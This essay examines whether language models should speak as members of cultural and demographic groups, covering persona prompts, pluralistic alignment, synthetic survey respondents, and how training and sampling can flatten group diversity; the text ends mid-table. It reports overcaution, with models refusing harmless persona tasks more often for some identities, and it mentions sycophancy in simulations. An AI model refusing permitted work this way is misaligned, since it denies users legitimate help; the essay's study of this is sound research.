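# Should Language Models Speak as Members of Cultures and Demographic Groups?

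## What it means for a model to speak as a member of a group

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow the words so far. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. By default, an assistant answers in its own standard voice, but anyone can instruct it to answer as a person of some stated identity, such as a Nigerian, a Black woman or a blind man. This instruction is called a persona prompt. Social scientists use persona prompts to simulate survey respondents, companies to test products, and ordinary users to hear how someone unlike themselves might see a question. People disagree about whether models should answer this way at all, and much of the disagreement arises because it is unclear what the model is doing when it complies.

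Prompts that ask a model to speak as a member of a group are often very short. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson gave four models instructions such as "Speak from the perspective of a woman living in America" for sixteen identities, then asked questions like "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" The models answered in the first person, as if from experience.

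A single line can have this effect because of how developers train the models. A model first learns to predict how documents continue, including novels, news stories and arguments on web forums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting a forum argument well requires some model of what the people arguing know, what they want and how they write. Developers then adjust the model so that it reliably produces one character, the helpful Assistant that users meet by default. On this account, which its proponents think is useful but perhaps incomplete, the Assistant is already a persona, and a persona prompt adds another on top of it.

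*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a simple example of the mechanism, in which a model continued a text about a physics demonstration with a bowling ball and a leaf. When the text described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted the two would fall at the same rate. When the text said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the bowling ball would land first. Only the description of Pat differed, and that changed which words were most likely to come next.

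The prompt "a woman living in America" fits well over a hundred million people and does not pick one out. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who starts without a settled character and narrows the possibilities as the scene goes on. A researcher who runs the same prompt a hundred times gets a hundred draws from a range of possible characters. No member of the group takes part in any of these draws. Women wrote some of the text the model learned from, but they do not see the question or approve the answer.

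In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) sampled 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning a persona to a model, which they crossed with three common ways of signalling the persona's identity. A researcher can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe someone in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or stage an interview in which the interviewee states her gender and race. The prompt can name the identity in an ordinary phrase, list it under a category ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only imply it through a name such as Ms. Hernandez. These choices change the output. The model also sometimes dropped the persona and answered as an AI assistant, and Lutz and colleagues had to discard those responses.

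The American polling organisation Pew Research Center wrote one of the more elaborate prompts for a test of simulated survey-takers (*Appendix A*, 2026). It begins with the role ("You are playing the role of a person with the following profile") and a long list of facts about that person. It then tells the model not to use encyclopaedic memory or fast arithmetic, to make the mistakes such a person might make, and to skip questions the person might find too sensitive. It also reminds the model that people with the same profile may answer differently. Most persona prompts contain no such instructions or reminder.

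### The default voice

People ask models to speak as members of particular groups partly because the models' default answers resemble those of some populations more than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with national survey data and found that the models' values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer as a "typical person" and placed the answers on a map of world cultures, where they fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. The results differ on the region, but neither places the models' answers closest to those of people in Africa or Asia, where most people live.

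This kind of lean also affects advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models for users in ten countries, and compared the 840 responses with the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The advice favoured the individual over the family or community more than local survey answers did. In Nigeria the gap was more than twice the average. Only in Japan was the advice more collectivist than present-day survey answers, which the paper attributes to traditional stereotypes. So a model can misrepresent a culture by ignoring its differences or by exaggerating them, and correcting the first fault may well make the second worse.

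Part of the Western lean probably enters in the second phase of training, when developers adjust a model to the judgements of human raters. If most raters come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, the training rewards answers those people like. Adding a nationality to the prompt avoids the expense of changing the raters or retraining the model. In the test by Tao and colleagues, this improved the match for 71 to 81% of countries in the later GPT versions, though some Western lean remained.

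### Three kinds of pluralism

Serving people with differing values is a rather vague goal for a model. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines it in three ways.

An Overton-pluralistic model responds to a question that has no settled answer by setting out all the reasonable ones. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. If asked whether the government should do more for people in need, the model would present the cases for more help, less help, and no change, without posing as anyone.

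Under distributional pluralism, a developer chooses a reference population, and the model should give each answer as often as that population does. For example, if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model should produce it 70% of the time (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

In steerable pluralism, the user or developer names a perspective and the model responds from it. Sorensen and colleagues require the response to be consistent with that perspective or follow from it. The perspective may come from a value, a school of philosophy, or a group of people who share a culture. Persona prompts are the simplest attempt at this kind of pluralism.

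A stricter version, which a program can score, comes from Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*. Here the letter a stands for an answer, and the model must choose one from a fixed set A:

a* = argmax p(a | d, s), over all a in A

Given a situation or question s and a perspective or demographic group d, the model estimates how probable each available answer is and returns the most probable one. In one example, s is a survey question about whether the government should provide more assistance, less, or about the same amount, and d is "liberal". The model reasons in the first person ("As a liberal, ... I think") and answers that the government should provide more.

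For a demographic group, Zhang and colleagues count as correct whatever answer the group's members most often chose in a survey. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), 69% of Republicans and Republican-leaning adults approved of Donald Trump's performance as president in April 2026. The correct answer for d = "Republican" is therefore "approve", and a model with a perfect score gives that answer every time, never reflecting the 31% who did not approve. A distributionally pluralistic model would answer "approve" about 69% of the time. So a model can be perfect by the steerable standard, in this strict form, and badly wrong by the distributional one. The formula is a fair test of whether a model can identify a group's most common view, but a model that follows it when speaking as a member of the group will express only that view.

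Another difficulty is that d can stand for either a value or a demographic trait. One of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used pairs situations with values, such as stealing food to feed orphans with the right to life and wellbeing, and the task is to judge whether the value supports the act. One can reason from the content of a value to an answer, but not from being Hispanic or being thirty years old. Sorensen and colleagues note that an ethical framework may leave only one faithful answer to a dilemma, while the members of a population may still disagree. They suggest that something like the Overton range may apply when members disagree, and they warn that broadly defined attributes carry a risk of stereotyping. Their looser definition allows an answer that a minority of the group would give, but provides no way to tell such an answer from a mistake.

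### Speaking as, reporting about and speaking for

"Giving a group's perspective" can mean any of three acts, which people in the debate often confuse. The question about the president can show how they differ. Suppose someone wants to know what Republicans think of Trump's performance.

A model can speak as a member of a group, as in "As a Republican, I approve of the job he's doing." This reads like testimony, but no Republican gave it. The sentence may be typical of the group, and a reader may find it convincing, but it can't be right or wrong about a person's opinion because there is no person whose opinion it reports. Calling it accurate because most Republicans would say the same treats it as an estimate of what most Republicans think, and the first-person form hides that estimate.

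A model can also report about the group, for example that 69% of Republicans and Republican leaners approved in April 2026, down from 84% in early 2025. Readers can check this figure because it has a date and a source, and it also shows that some members did not approve. A report can be false or out of date, but readers can then measure the error.

A model can also speak for the group, which means presenting its interests to someone making a decision. For example, a model advising a party committee on its choice of candidates might say, "Republican voters want candidates who stand with the president." This claim goes beyond the survey, since people may approve of a president and still prefer an independent-minded senator. Even if the claim were true, the committee could fairly ask who had authorised the model to make it. Being accurate does not give the model that authority, just as being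 well informed about someone does not entitle a stranger to sign a contract on their behalf.

The example is too easy in one respect. People join or favour a party largely because of their opinions, so "approves" is easy to infer from "Republican". It is much harder to infer a view on immigration from "Muslim woman" or "person with impaired vision", so a model that begins "I, as a Muslim woman, think" has to add far more that isn't in the prompt.

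In practice, speaking as a member of a group easily turns into speaking for it. Wang and colleagues discuss first-person simulated answers under the heading of speaking for others. They draw a comparison with disability politics, where relatives and caretakers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Strictly, a simulated autistic person in a chat window speaks for nobody. But if an official reads a few hundred such answers instead of asking autistic people, the official is treating the answers as speaking for them. The grammatical person of the prompt doesn't determine which kind of speech the model produces. "Think of a Hispanic woman" is in the third person, yet the model still produces an invented individual rather than a finding about Hispanic women.

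### Where simulated members appear

The most ordinary setting is a private conversation. A user planning a difficult talk with a devout relative, or writing a character in a novel, asks the model to speak as that person, and nobody else needs to read the result. Assistants can also personalise their answers to a user's age or nationality, but tailoring an answer to a Kenyan user is different from speaking as a Kenyan. Ziems and colleagues class adapting answers to the user under steerable pluralism too.

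Research is the setting with the largest literature. A synthetic respondent is a model-generated stand-in for a person in a survey, interview or product test, and pollsters call a set of them a silicon sample. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 questions adapted from the World Values Survey to four recent models under thirteen country conditions, including Egypt and Colombia. Synthetic respondents appeal to pollsters because a model always answers, while few people do. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by the survey firm Verasight, estimates that only 0.5 to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and messages and complete an interview.

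A digital twin is a synthetic respondent based on one real person. Researchers give a model that person's recorded profile and ask it to answer as he or she would. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes twins for several thousand members of its survey panel. Each profile contained the usual demographic facts, along with details such as county of residence, religious attendance, disability, union membership and past votes. It also included 71 items from an earlier survey of political attitudes and observations about the person by a second model acting as a social scientist. The model answered the survey one question at a time, in Spanish if the real person had done so, and each new prompt included its previous answers for that twin. Race or sex is only one entry in such a long profile, which makes this method very different from prompting a model with only "a Black woman."

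Pew could have asked the model directly what percentage of each group held each view, which would have been reporting about the groups rather than speaking as their members. Pew acknowledges that such group-level estimates are generally more accurate, but it chose twins because they show where a model goes wrong and for whom. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly. Having a model speak as many individual people may therefore be a roundabout way to learn a fact about a group.

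Digital twins also have uses outside research. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) mentions twins that negotiate, work or even date on a person's behalf. That person may have asked for the twin, but a group has hardly ever asked for a model to portray it.

People also use persona prompts in data labelling, the work of marking examples that other software will learn from. Whether a message is offensive depends partly on who reads it, so a company may want labels from readers of several races, and prompting a model with several personas is cheaper than hiring several panels of people. Finally, some firms sell synthetic users on whom clients can test products, and others offer the public chatbots with a name, a personality and sometimes an ethnicity. A user who writes a persona prompt in a private chat knows what is in it, but someone who meets a ready-made character or reads a chart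 of synthetic opinion may not know that a prompt exists.

People disagree about whether a language model should speak as a member of a culture or demographic group. Some say it should, because a model that can take any group's perspective serves more people than a model fixed to one default. Others say it should not, because it misrepresents the people it imitates and takes the place of people who were never asked. Still others would accept it only under certain conditions, depending on what the voice is for and what form it takes.

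## The case for models that can take any group's perspective

People who defend steerable models base their case on what such models would do for users, researchers and public debate. Few of them think it good in itself for a program to say "I, as a Nigerian". Their four arguments have different premises, so one can accept some and reject others. The arguments also differ in how much they depend on role-play. An argument that would work just as well if the model never said "I" supports giving models accurate knowledge of groups, but not persona prompts in particular.

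### No default is neutral

The first argument starts from the default voice:

1. Every default answer to a contested question favours some outlook.
2. A model that nobody can steer gives everyone its default answer.
3. Therefore, a model that nobody can steer imposes one outlook on everyone.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, defend the first premise for political questions. A moderate answer between left and right is itself a political position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also faces technical obstacles. The raters and the people who select the training data have their own leanings. Since a model's answers vary from one run to the next, even a model that was neutral on average would lean in particular conversations.

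Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured the political lean of models' answers. They asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on issues such as abortion and gun control, then had them rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from the liberal side. Grok's did not, and its lean changed direction from issue to issue.

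The same experiment weakens the inference from "no default is neutral" to "models must be steerable". Stray and colleagues also tested balanced answers, which gave each side a short paragraph and closed by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Approval of these answers differed between the two sides by less than 5% on average. So a default that both sides accept about equally is possible, at least for American policy questions with two sides. Fisher and colleagues allow for this, since they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to approximate it. One gives each user a model that shares the user's leanings. They rate this approach well for usefulness and user control but poorly for fairness and safety. Others present every reasonable view or label an answer's bias.

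Sorensen and colleagues raise a broader objection, which better defaults would only partly address. Training on human preferences fits a model to the average rater, so it treats disagreement between people as noise rather than as information about them. They also point out that many societies value the acceptance of competing outlooks for its own sake. But none of this requires a model to speak as a member of any group. If a model gives more weight to family obligations when a user asks it to, the user gets advice that departs from the default without any role-play.

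### Serving people whose values differ from the default

The second argument is that if training fixes a model to one outlook so firmly that instructions cannot change it, the model is of little use to people with other outlooks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that may reasonably suggest a recipe with animal products by default, but should switch when it learns that the user is vegan. A narrow default does little harm as long as the user can override it.

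Their experiments show how a model can lose that flexibility. They took questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained three models towards one end and checked at intervals whether the models could still answer from the other end when told to. At first the models followed either instruction easily. As training continued, they chose the trained answer on nearly all new questions, and increasingly did so even when the prompt asked for the opposite. The effect spread to questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

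A formula for training by reward explains why defaults narrow so sharply. Suppose every answer expressing one view earns at least Δ more reward than every answer expressing the other. At the optimum,

odds of the favoured view after training ≥ exp(βΔ) × odds before training

where β is larger the less the training penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If the model begins evenly divided and βΔ is 3, the favoured view ends up at least 20 times as likely as the other. If βΔ is 6, the figure is about 400. In this way a slight majority among the raters can become near-unanimity in the model.

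The formula describes only the default. When steering failed, the models had mostly lost the ability to tell which answer matched the requested view. In a small share of cases, they could identify the right answer but still didn't give it. Dierking and colleagues then retrained one of the models, Llama 3.1, only on questions of the form "which of these answers expresses this view?" Its steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and it largely kept its trained default. Some of that gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The original training was also deliberately one-sided, unlike that of commercial models, so the result demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure any product. Still, it suggests that developers can choose a default and leave users able to steer the model away from it.

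The steering prompts in the main experiments named a principle, such as giving priority to personal choice, and did not tell the model to be a person from an individualist country. This difference matters a good deal for the second argument, because the vegan wants a recipe without eggs and doesn't need the model to begin with "As a vegan, I love lentils." Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, also use a principle to illustrate steerable pluralism. In their example, a model considers whether a city should expand car-free streets, on the condition that access for people with limited mobility comes first. It passes if it explains and follows that priority coherently. Having the model speak as a disabled person would add nothing to the test. Wu and Bodhwani also warn against assuming that a demographic group has a canonical viewpoint.

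Adapting to a user's perspective on request is also easier to justify than speaking as if the model shared the user's identity, because the user has authorised it. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) contrasts guidance that people consent to with goals that technical experts set for them, and warns that hidden values in a system can turn help into paternalism. A Muslim user who asks for inheritance advice consistent with Islamic law has given the model permission to adapt its advice, which it would not have if it guessed her religion from her name and adjusted the advice without telling her. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) recommends that systems not infer protected identities unless these are relevant and the user has supplied them.

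How much users gain when a model takes their group's perspective depends on the subject. In politics the gain may be small, since Stray and colleagues found that balanced answers lost less than 10% in approval, on average, compared with answers that took the rater's side. Users probably lose more when a model gives them the wrong recipe or advice that ignores a religious duty. Taking a group's perspective can also help outside conversation. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, steered models with only 50 annotated examples, which reduced the number of harmless messages the models wrongly labelled as hate speech.

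A worse problem for this argument is that steering works least well for some of the people who need it most. *DiSCo* (2026) tested whether models would choose culturally fitting answers when a prompt mentioned a location. They did so 43 to 57% of the time, or 50 to 66% when the prompt also asked for something locally appropriate, compared with 25% for random choice. But for underrepresented cultures, mentioning the location had almost no effect. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also found that American and British content dominated even after explicit cultural prompts. Intervening inside the model worked better than prompting alone, which suggests that the models contain more knowledge about some of these cultures than prompting draws out.

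### Who decides which perspectives are allowed

Sorensen and colleagues concede that a steerable model needs a list of attributes that users can steer it towards, and that the choice of attributes may be subjective or arbitrary. They favour a wide but limited range. Developers might exclude hate speech, for example. Their definition leaves open who sets the limits.

Developers already set some limits on the perspectives a model will take. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that models refused to adopt the persona of a fascist in about 10.5% of cases, the highest rate among the ideologies it tested, compared with 3.9% for a nationalist. Few would object to that difference, but other cases are harder. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) gave models prompts that favoured either individual rights or government power. Gemma 3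 27B's responses shifted a lot between the two in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted in some languages. Gemma did better by the standard of steerable pluralism, but its flexibility is a weakness if the goal is to protect rights, and the paper treats it as susceptibility to manipulation.

The first argument, that no default answer is neutral, also applies to any list of permitted perspectives. Its supporters can reply, with Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees and that a long list imposes less than a single outlook does. That seems right, but it means steerability reduces the developer's power over what users hear without removing it. Ratto and colleagues would make someone answerable for the selection of roles, with a record of why the system chose a role and whether anyone objected. Laukkonen and colleagues would spread the decision among many centres of oversight,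 so that no single institution controls it.

### Simulated participants in research

The third argument is that simulated participants could help researchers who study people. Recruiting participants costs money, which keeps many researchers in poorer countries out of the field, and some groups are hard to reach even with funding. Other studies would distress those who took part. Researchers have already simulated one famous example, Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. Some paid work is distressing too. Ziems and colleagues describe safety and moderation workers who spend long periods with toxic or disturbing material. A model that predicted which messages a group would find abusive might spare its members from reading them.

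Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, make the most careful version of the case. They note that simulating the data for a typical experiment would have cost tens of dollars in 2024. They admit that results so far are limited and name five problems that simulations must overcome.

The first problem is that simulated people vary too little. In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one below the opponent's. Models nearly always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied widely around a median of 17. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding more individual detail to prompts, such as transcripts of long interviews, and varying the model's word selection more.

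Bias here means systematic error about particular groups, which is not quite the usual sense of the word. A model trained to avoid stereotypes may represent half of all chief executives as women, although men led about 90% of the largest American companies in 2024. That would make a simulation inaccurate, as would making most pharmacists male, since about 60% of American pharmacists are women. The proposed remedy is to remove the biases that reduce accuracy and to convey demographic traits through context instead of stating them. A bare label may lead the model to draw on text written about a group, such as a blog post on race, and to predict what the group's most typical member would say.

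The third problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user. Developers train assistants to be agreeable, which people often aren't. In trust games, for example, GPT-4 was more trusting than human players. To address this, Anthis and colleagues recommend that researchers move away from prompts that begin "You are a..." and instead ask the model to predict, as an outside expert, how people would respond.

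The last two problems, alienness and generalization, are more fundamental. Alienness means that a model may match human behaviour on the surface while producing it by quite different means. In personality tests, models reproduced the broad patterns but failed on individual items. Generalization is the ability to stay accurate about people, questions and events that researchers have not yet studied, and the evidence on it is mixed. A model whose training data ended in October 2019 reproduced the views that American liberals and conservatives later held on masks and vaccine mandates. In another project, a model couldn't predict what people would pay for unusual toothpaste flavours, even after further training on survey data about common ones.

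Anthis and colleagues think all five problems are tractable because most studies have tried only a few of the available methods, models keep improving, and researchers can test simulations against results that no model has seen. In the largest such test, GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real average effects, compared with 0.84 for laypeople's predictions. Anthis and colleagues offer methods that researchers can try now for diversity, bias and sycophancy, but they rely more on future theory and models for alienness and generalization, so their claim of tractability is partly a forecast. Simulations also tend to succeed where group identity matters least. In the test of 70 experiments, GPT-4 poorly predicted how effects differed by gender or ethnicity. And since Anthis and colleagues treat underrepresented groups as a generalization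 problem, simulation is likely to be least reliable for the people who are hardest to reach.

This explains why they endorse only pilot and exploratory studies for now. A pilot study looks for flaws and possibilities, and the later study with real people can correct any false ones at modest cost, but a simulated final result would have no such check.

They also answer critics who object to replacing human participants. They say that nobody in the literature proposes relying entirely on simulation, and that most researchers would agree it should not replace people completely. This reply is fair but limited, because they also look forward to complete studies without human subjects where recruiting them is possible but impractical, for example for students with little money. Including people in other studies does little for those left out of these.

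Most of this third argument does not require models to speak in the first person, and the advice to use expert predictions weighs against it. The exception is a tool for finding faults in draft questionnaires, presented in *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026). It creates 50 simulated participants, records how each reasons before answering, and looks for disagreement about what a question means. One question, about how often participants had met AI-generated content, mixed up exposure with the ability to notice it. Simulated participants unfamiliar with AI answered "rarely" because they doubted they could recognise such content, while those familiar with AI answered "often" because they thought they could.

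Simulated participants can expose a question that people could read in incompatible ways even if neither the personas nor their answers are accurate, because such a question is defective whoever supplied the readings. This answers critics who say that simulated people are unrealistic, and Hazra and colleagues explicitly reject using the tool to replace human studies. The tool also produced useful criticisms that a model reviewing the design without simulated participants did not, so the role-play itself seems to help. Twelve experienced researchers who tried the tool on their own studies found it useful. But the benefit comes from the variety of readings, which is no reason to believe what any simulated participant says about a group.

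### Questioning a view one would otherwise not meet

The fourth argument, and the oldest, is that a model that can take any position can help people understand views they oppose. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* that people should know opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form", a phrase that Stray and colleagues quote in support of balanced answers. Someone who would never ask a neighbour why she opposes abortion can ask a model instead, and can follow up with rude questions without damaging a friendship. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which exposure to diverse ideas improved deliberation, and they list deliberation among the uses of steering.

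This argument supports first-person speech better than the other three do. A reader can't question a written summary, whereas a model that defends one position through a long exchange makes the user deal with its replies. But a model can defend a position without claiming an identity. It can argue for gun rights, for example, without saying it grew up on a farm. Identity is essential only when the user wants to know what it is like to be someone, and the model has no experience of its own to report. Mill also wanted people to hear arguments from those who actually believe them, a condition that no model clearly meets.

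Leaving the choice to users creates another problem. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, so those who would gain most from an opposing view may be the least likely to request one. The second and fourth arguments therefore conflict, since a conservative who can choose to question a socialist can also choose never to hear from one. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source that everyone trusts than several that hostile groups trust separately. Experiments can test whether users who request an opposing view learn from it, but not whether other users will request one.

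### What refusal costs

Defenders of steerability argue that if models are forbidden to speak as members of a group, users will still get an answer, but in the model's default voice. Fisher and colleagues add that refusal can keep information from people who need it, such as members of a minority who want to know their rights, and that a model that refuses only one side's requests is biased overall.

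Models have refused some personas more often than others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models a persona and a harmless task, such as rating how offensive a text was. On average, the models refused about 15% of the time for a Black persona, 8% for a Muslim one and 4% for an able-bodied one. The white persona had the second-highest rate, about 12%, so the models may have been reacting to any mention of race. Refusals have also become rarer in newer generations of most model families, although they rose in the second generation of Gemma. On the offensiveness task, one Llama 2 model refused 87% of the time and one Llama 3.2 model 0.1%. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas.

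A system can also harm users less visibly, by answering a request with nothing suitable instead of refusing it. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) examines synthetic speech for people who use communication aids. American and British voices dominate commercial systems, and gender-neutral ones hardly exist. A user whose identity lies outside that range gets a voice that doesn't fit, and the system gives no sign of the problem. People who use these aids clearly need to speak in the first person, and the device says words they have chosen. The case lends little support to persona prompts, because no member of the group chooses the words in those.

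One objection to models refusing to speak as members of a group is that refusal leaves users with only the model's default view. This objection is strongest when the model offers nothing else. A model asked what Deaf parents would think of a new school policy can report what Deaf parents have said about similar policies, including where they disagreed, instead of inventing a Deaf parent or giving its default opinion. But some requests, such as dialogue for a novel, do call for a voice, and survey figures are little help with those. If a developer allowed such dialogue for a Texan rancher but refused it for a Muslim grandmother, people like her would be missing from the stories the model helps write.

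## The objection that identity prompts misportray, flatten and essentialize

Critics of persona prompts make three objections, and Wang and colleagues argue for all of them. The first is misportrayal, in which a simulated voice resembles what outsiders say about a group more than what its members say about themselves. Muslim grandmothers, for example, gain little from a character in a story who is only what other people imagine them to be. The second is flattening, in which simulated members of a group differ from one another less than real members do. The third is essentialism, which treats a social identity as a fixed inner nature that explains what a group's members think and do.

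The complaints have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others. A model could accurately reproduce one real member's voice but still flatten the group by giving everyone in it that voice. Even if the simulated members were accurate and varied, whoever wrote the prompt might still essentialize them by wrongly assuming that belonging to the group explains what they say.

### Who writes the text that names a group

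Most of the text that models learn from does not record its author's identity. A woman who reviews a dishwasher online seldom mentions that she is a woman, so her review does not help a model connect the word "woman" with the way she writes. When a text does mention an identity, the writer is often someone who does not share it. The phrase "a blind person" appears in charity appeals, medical advice and novels by sighted authors, as well as in what blind people write. A model prompted with this phrase imitates texts that contain it, so it may well produce an outsider's idea of blindness.

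When Wang and colleagues asked for a visually impaired person's views on immigration, one model replied that the speaker might be unable to "visually observe the nuances" of the border with Mexico. Sighted people who imagine blindness tend to think first of what a blind person cannot see. But few people have observed the border, and a blind voter's opinion of immigration presumably depends on the same things as anyone else's, such as wages or relatives abroad.

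If models misportray groups because they learn from outsiders' text, the misportrayal should be worst for the groups that outsiders name most often, which need not be small or poor. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention being White because they treat it as the norm, while people of other races do mention that someone is White. In their experiment, simulated White people describing their own lives did sound more like outsiders imitating White people than like White people themselves.

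*Large Language Models Cannot Replace Human Participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), an early and shorter version of the argument, mentions exceptions to the general claim about authorship: autobiographies and texts whose authors have names that suggest an identity. The paper argues that these are outweighed in cases such as autism, which outsiders have long described in medical terms, but it does not measure the balance. Nobody counted how many sentences containing "non-binary person" came from non-binary people, who write a good deal about themselves online.

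A model can also learn how a group writes from text that never names the group. For example, predicting the letters page of a Lagos newspaper requires learning how some Nigerians argue. The model may therefore be able to write in the in-group voice even when the label in the prompt fails to elicit it. Wang and colleagues' own remedy relies on this possibility. They replaced "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because a name often appears next to text that its owner wrote. The simulated Black men and women then often sounded more like real ones, though not fully, and the change helped White personas less.

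So the argument gives a good reason to expect misportrayal from short prompts that name a group, and a weaker one to expect it from every kind of simulation. Wang and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way, exempting models that learn from data linking authors' identities to what they wrote. Such data would still leave out people who have written nothing online, including the 37% of the world's population who, by their figure, have never used the internet.

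### Does the training loss reward uniform answers?

Wang and colleagues trace flattening to cross-entropy, the quantity that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text. For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. They argue that because this rewards a model for making likely text likely, it discourages a wide range of answers and erases differences within a group. Cross-entropy does reward a model for this, but it doesn't follow that it narrows the range of answers or erases those differences.

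Suppose that 60% of a group answers yes to a question and 40% answers no, and that the training text reflects this split. If the model gives yes a probability of q, its expected loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when q is 0.6. If the model flattens the group by raising q to 0.95, the loss rises to about 1.23, because the penalty is large each time someone says no. Setting q to 0.5, the equivalent of tossing a coin, would do better, with a loss of 0.69. A model that gave the minority answer zero probability would have an infinite expected loss.

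The same holds beyond this example. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. For the group above, this chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. They prove that a model's match rate can differ from the true rate by at most the square root of its excess loss, which is how far its loss is above the lowest possible. With an excess loss of 0.01, two simulated members could match at most 62% of the time. A model trained on limited data will still make mistakes, but Skobelev and colleagues show that these can make its answers either too uniform or too varied.

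However, their theorem guarantees only that the model's variety is close to that of the text, not that the model matches the group. If people who mention being non-binary mostly do so when writing about pronouns, a perfectly trained model will have its non-binary characters talk about pronouns too. The flatness then comes from who wrote the text and why, as misportrayal does.

Wang and colleagues may therefore be right that simulated groups are flat but wrong about why. Their experiment can't determine the reason, because all four models they used had received further training after learning to predict text.

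### How a divided group becomes unanimous

A model can learn the 60/40 split exactly and still produce a unanimous group. If a researcher runs the same prompt a hundred times and takes the most likely answer each time, all hundred simulated members say yes. A setting called temperature controls this. The software raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the split at 60/40, and 0.5 makes it about 69/31. At zero, the software always picks the most likely answer, so the split becomes 100/0.

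Simulations are often scored by how often each simulated person gives the same answer as the real person it stands for, which rewards flattening. If 60% of the real people answer yes, a model that always says yes is right 60% of the time, while one that says yes at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, found the same incentive in 10,000 real answers to six World Values Survey questions from twelve countries. Always giving each country's most common answer scored 63.2%, despite showing no variation within any country, while the best model scored 57.9%.

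Each of Ziaei's simulated people had a profile of about 60 words, so the most likely answer could differ from person to person. Ziaei calculates that an ideal guesser with nothing but these profiles would retain only about 31% of the variety in the real answers, measured by standard deviation.

Preference training, which rewards a model for the answers that raters like, can change the probabilities themselves. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that at the optimum

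odds after training = odds before training × (odds among raters)^(1/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the model's starting point, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, the odds among them are 1.5. With λ at 0.1, the exponent is ten, and a model that began evenly divided ends up giving that answer about 98% of the time. If 80% of raters prefer it, the figure is 99.9999%.

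These are raters' preferences between answers, not the opinions of the group portrayed. If 60% of raters find one portrait of a Nigerian more convincing, that portrait will displace the others, whatever Nigerians think of it. Slocum and colleagues also propose a version of the training that controls variety separately. In theory it can reproduce a 60/40 split, but in practice a compromise between variety and quality gave them the best results.

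The formula describes an optimum, and actual models may behave differently. Ziaei followed one family of models, built on Llama 3.1 70B, through successive stages of training. In the table, a spread of 1 means the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

| Stage of training | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries | Exact matches |
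|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 1.21 | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After learning from example answers | 0.81 | 0.43 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 | 49.7% |
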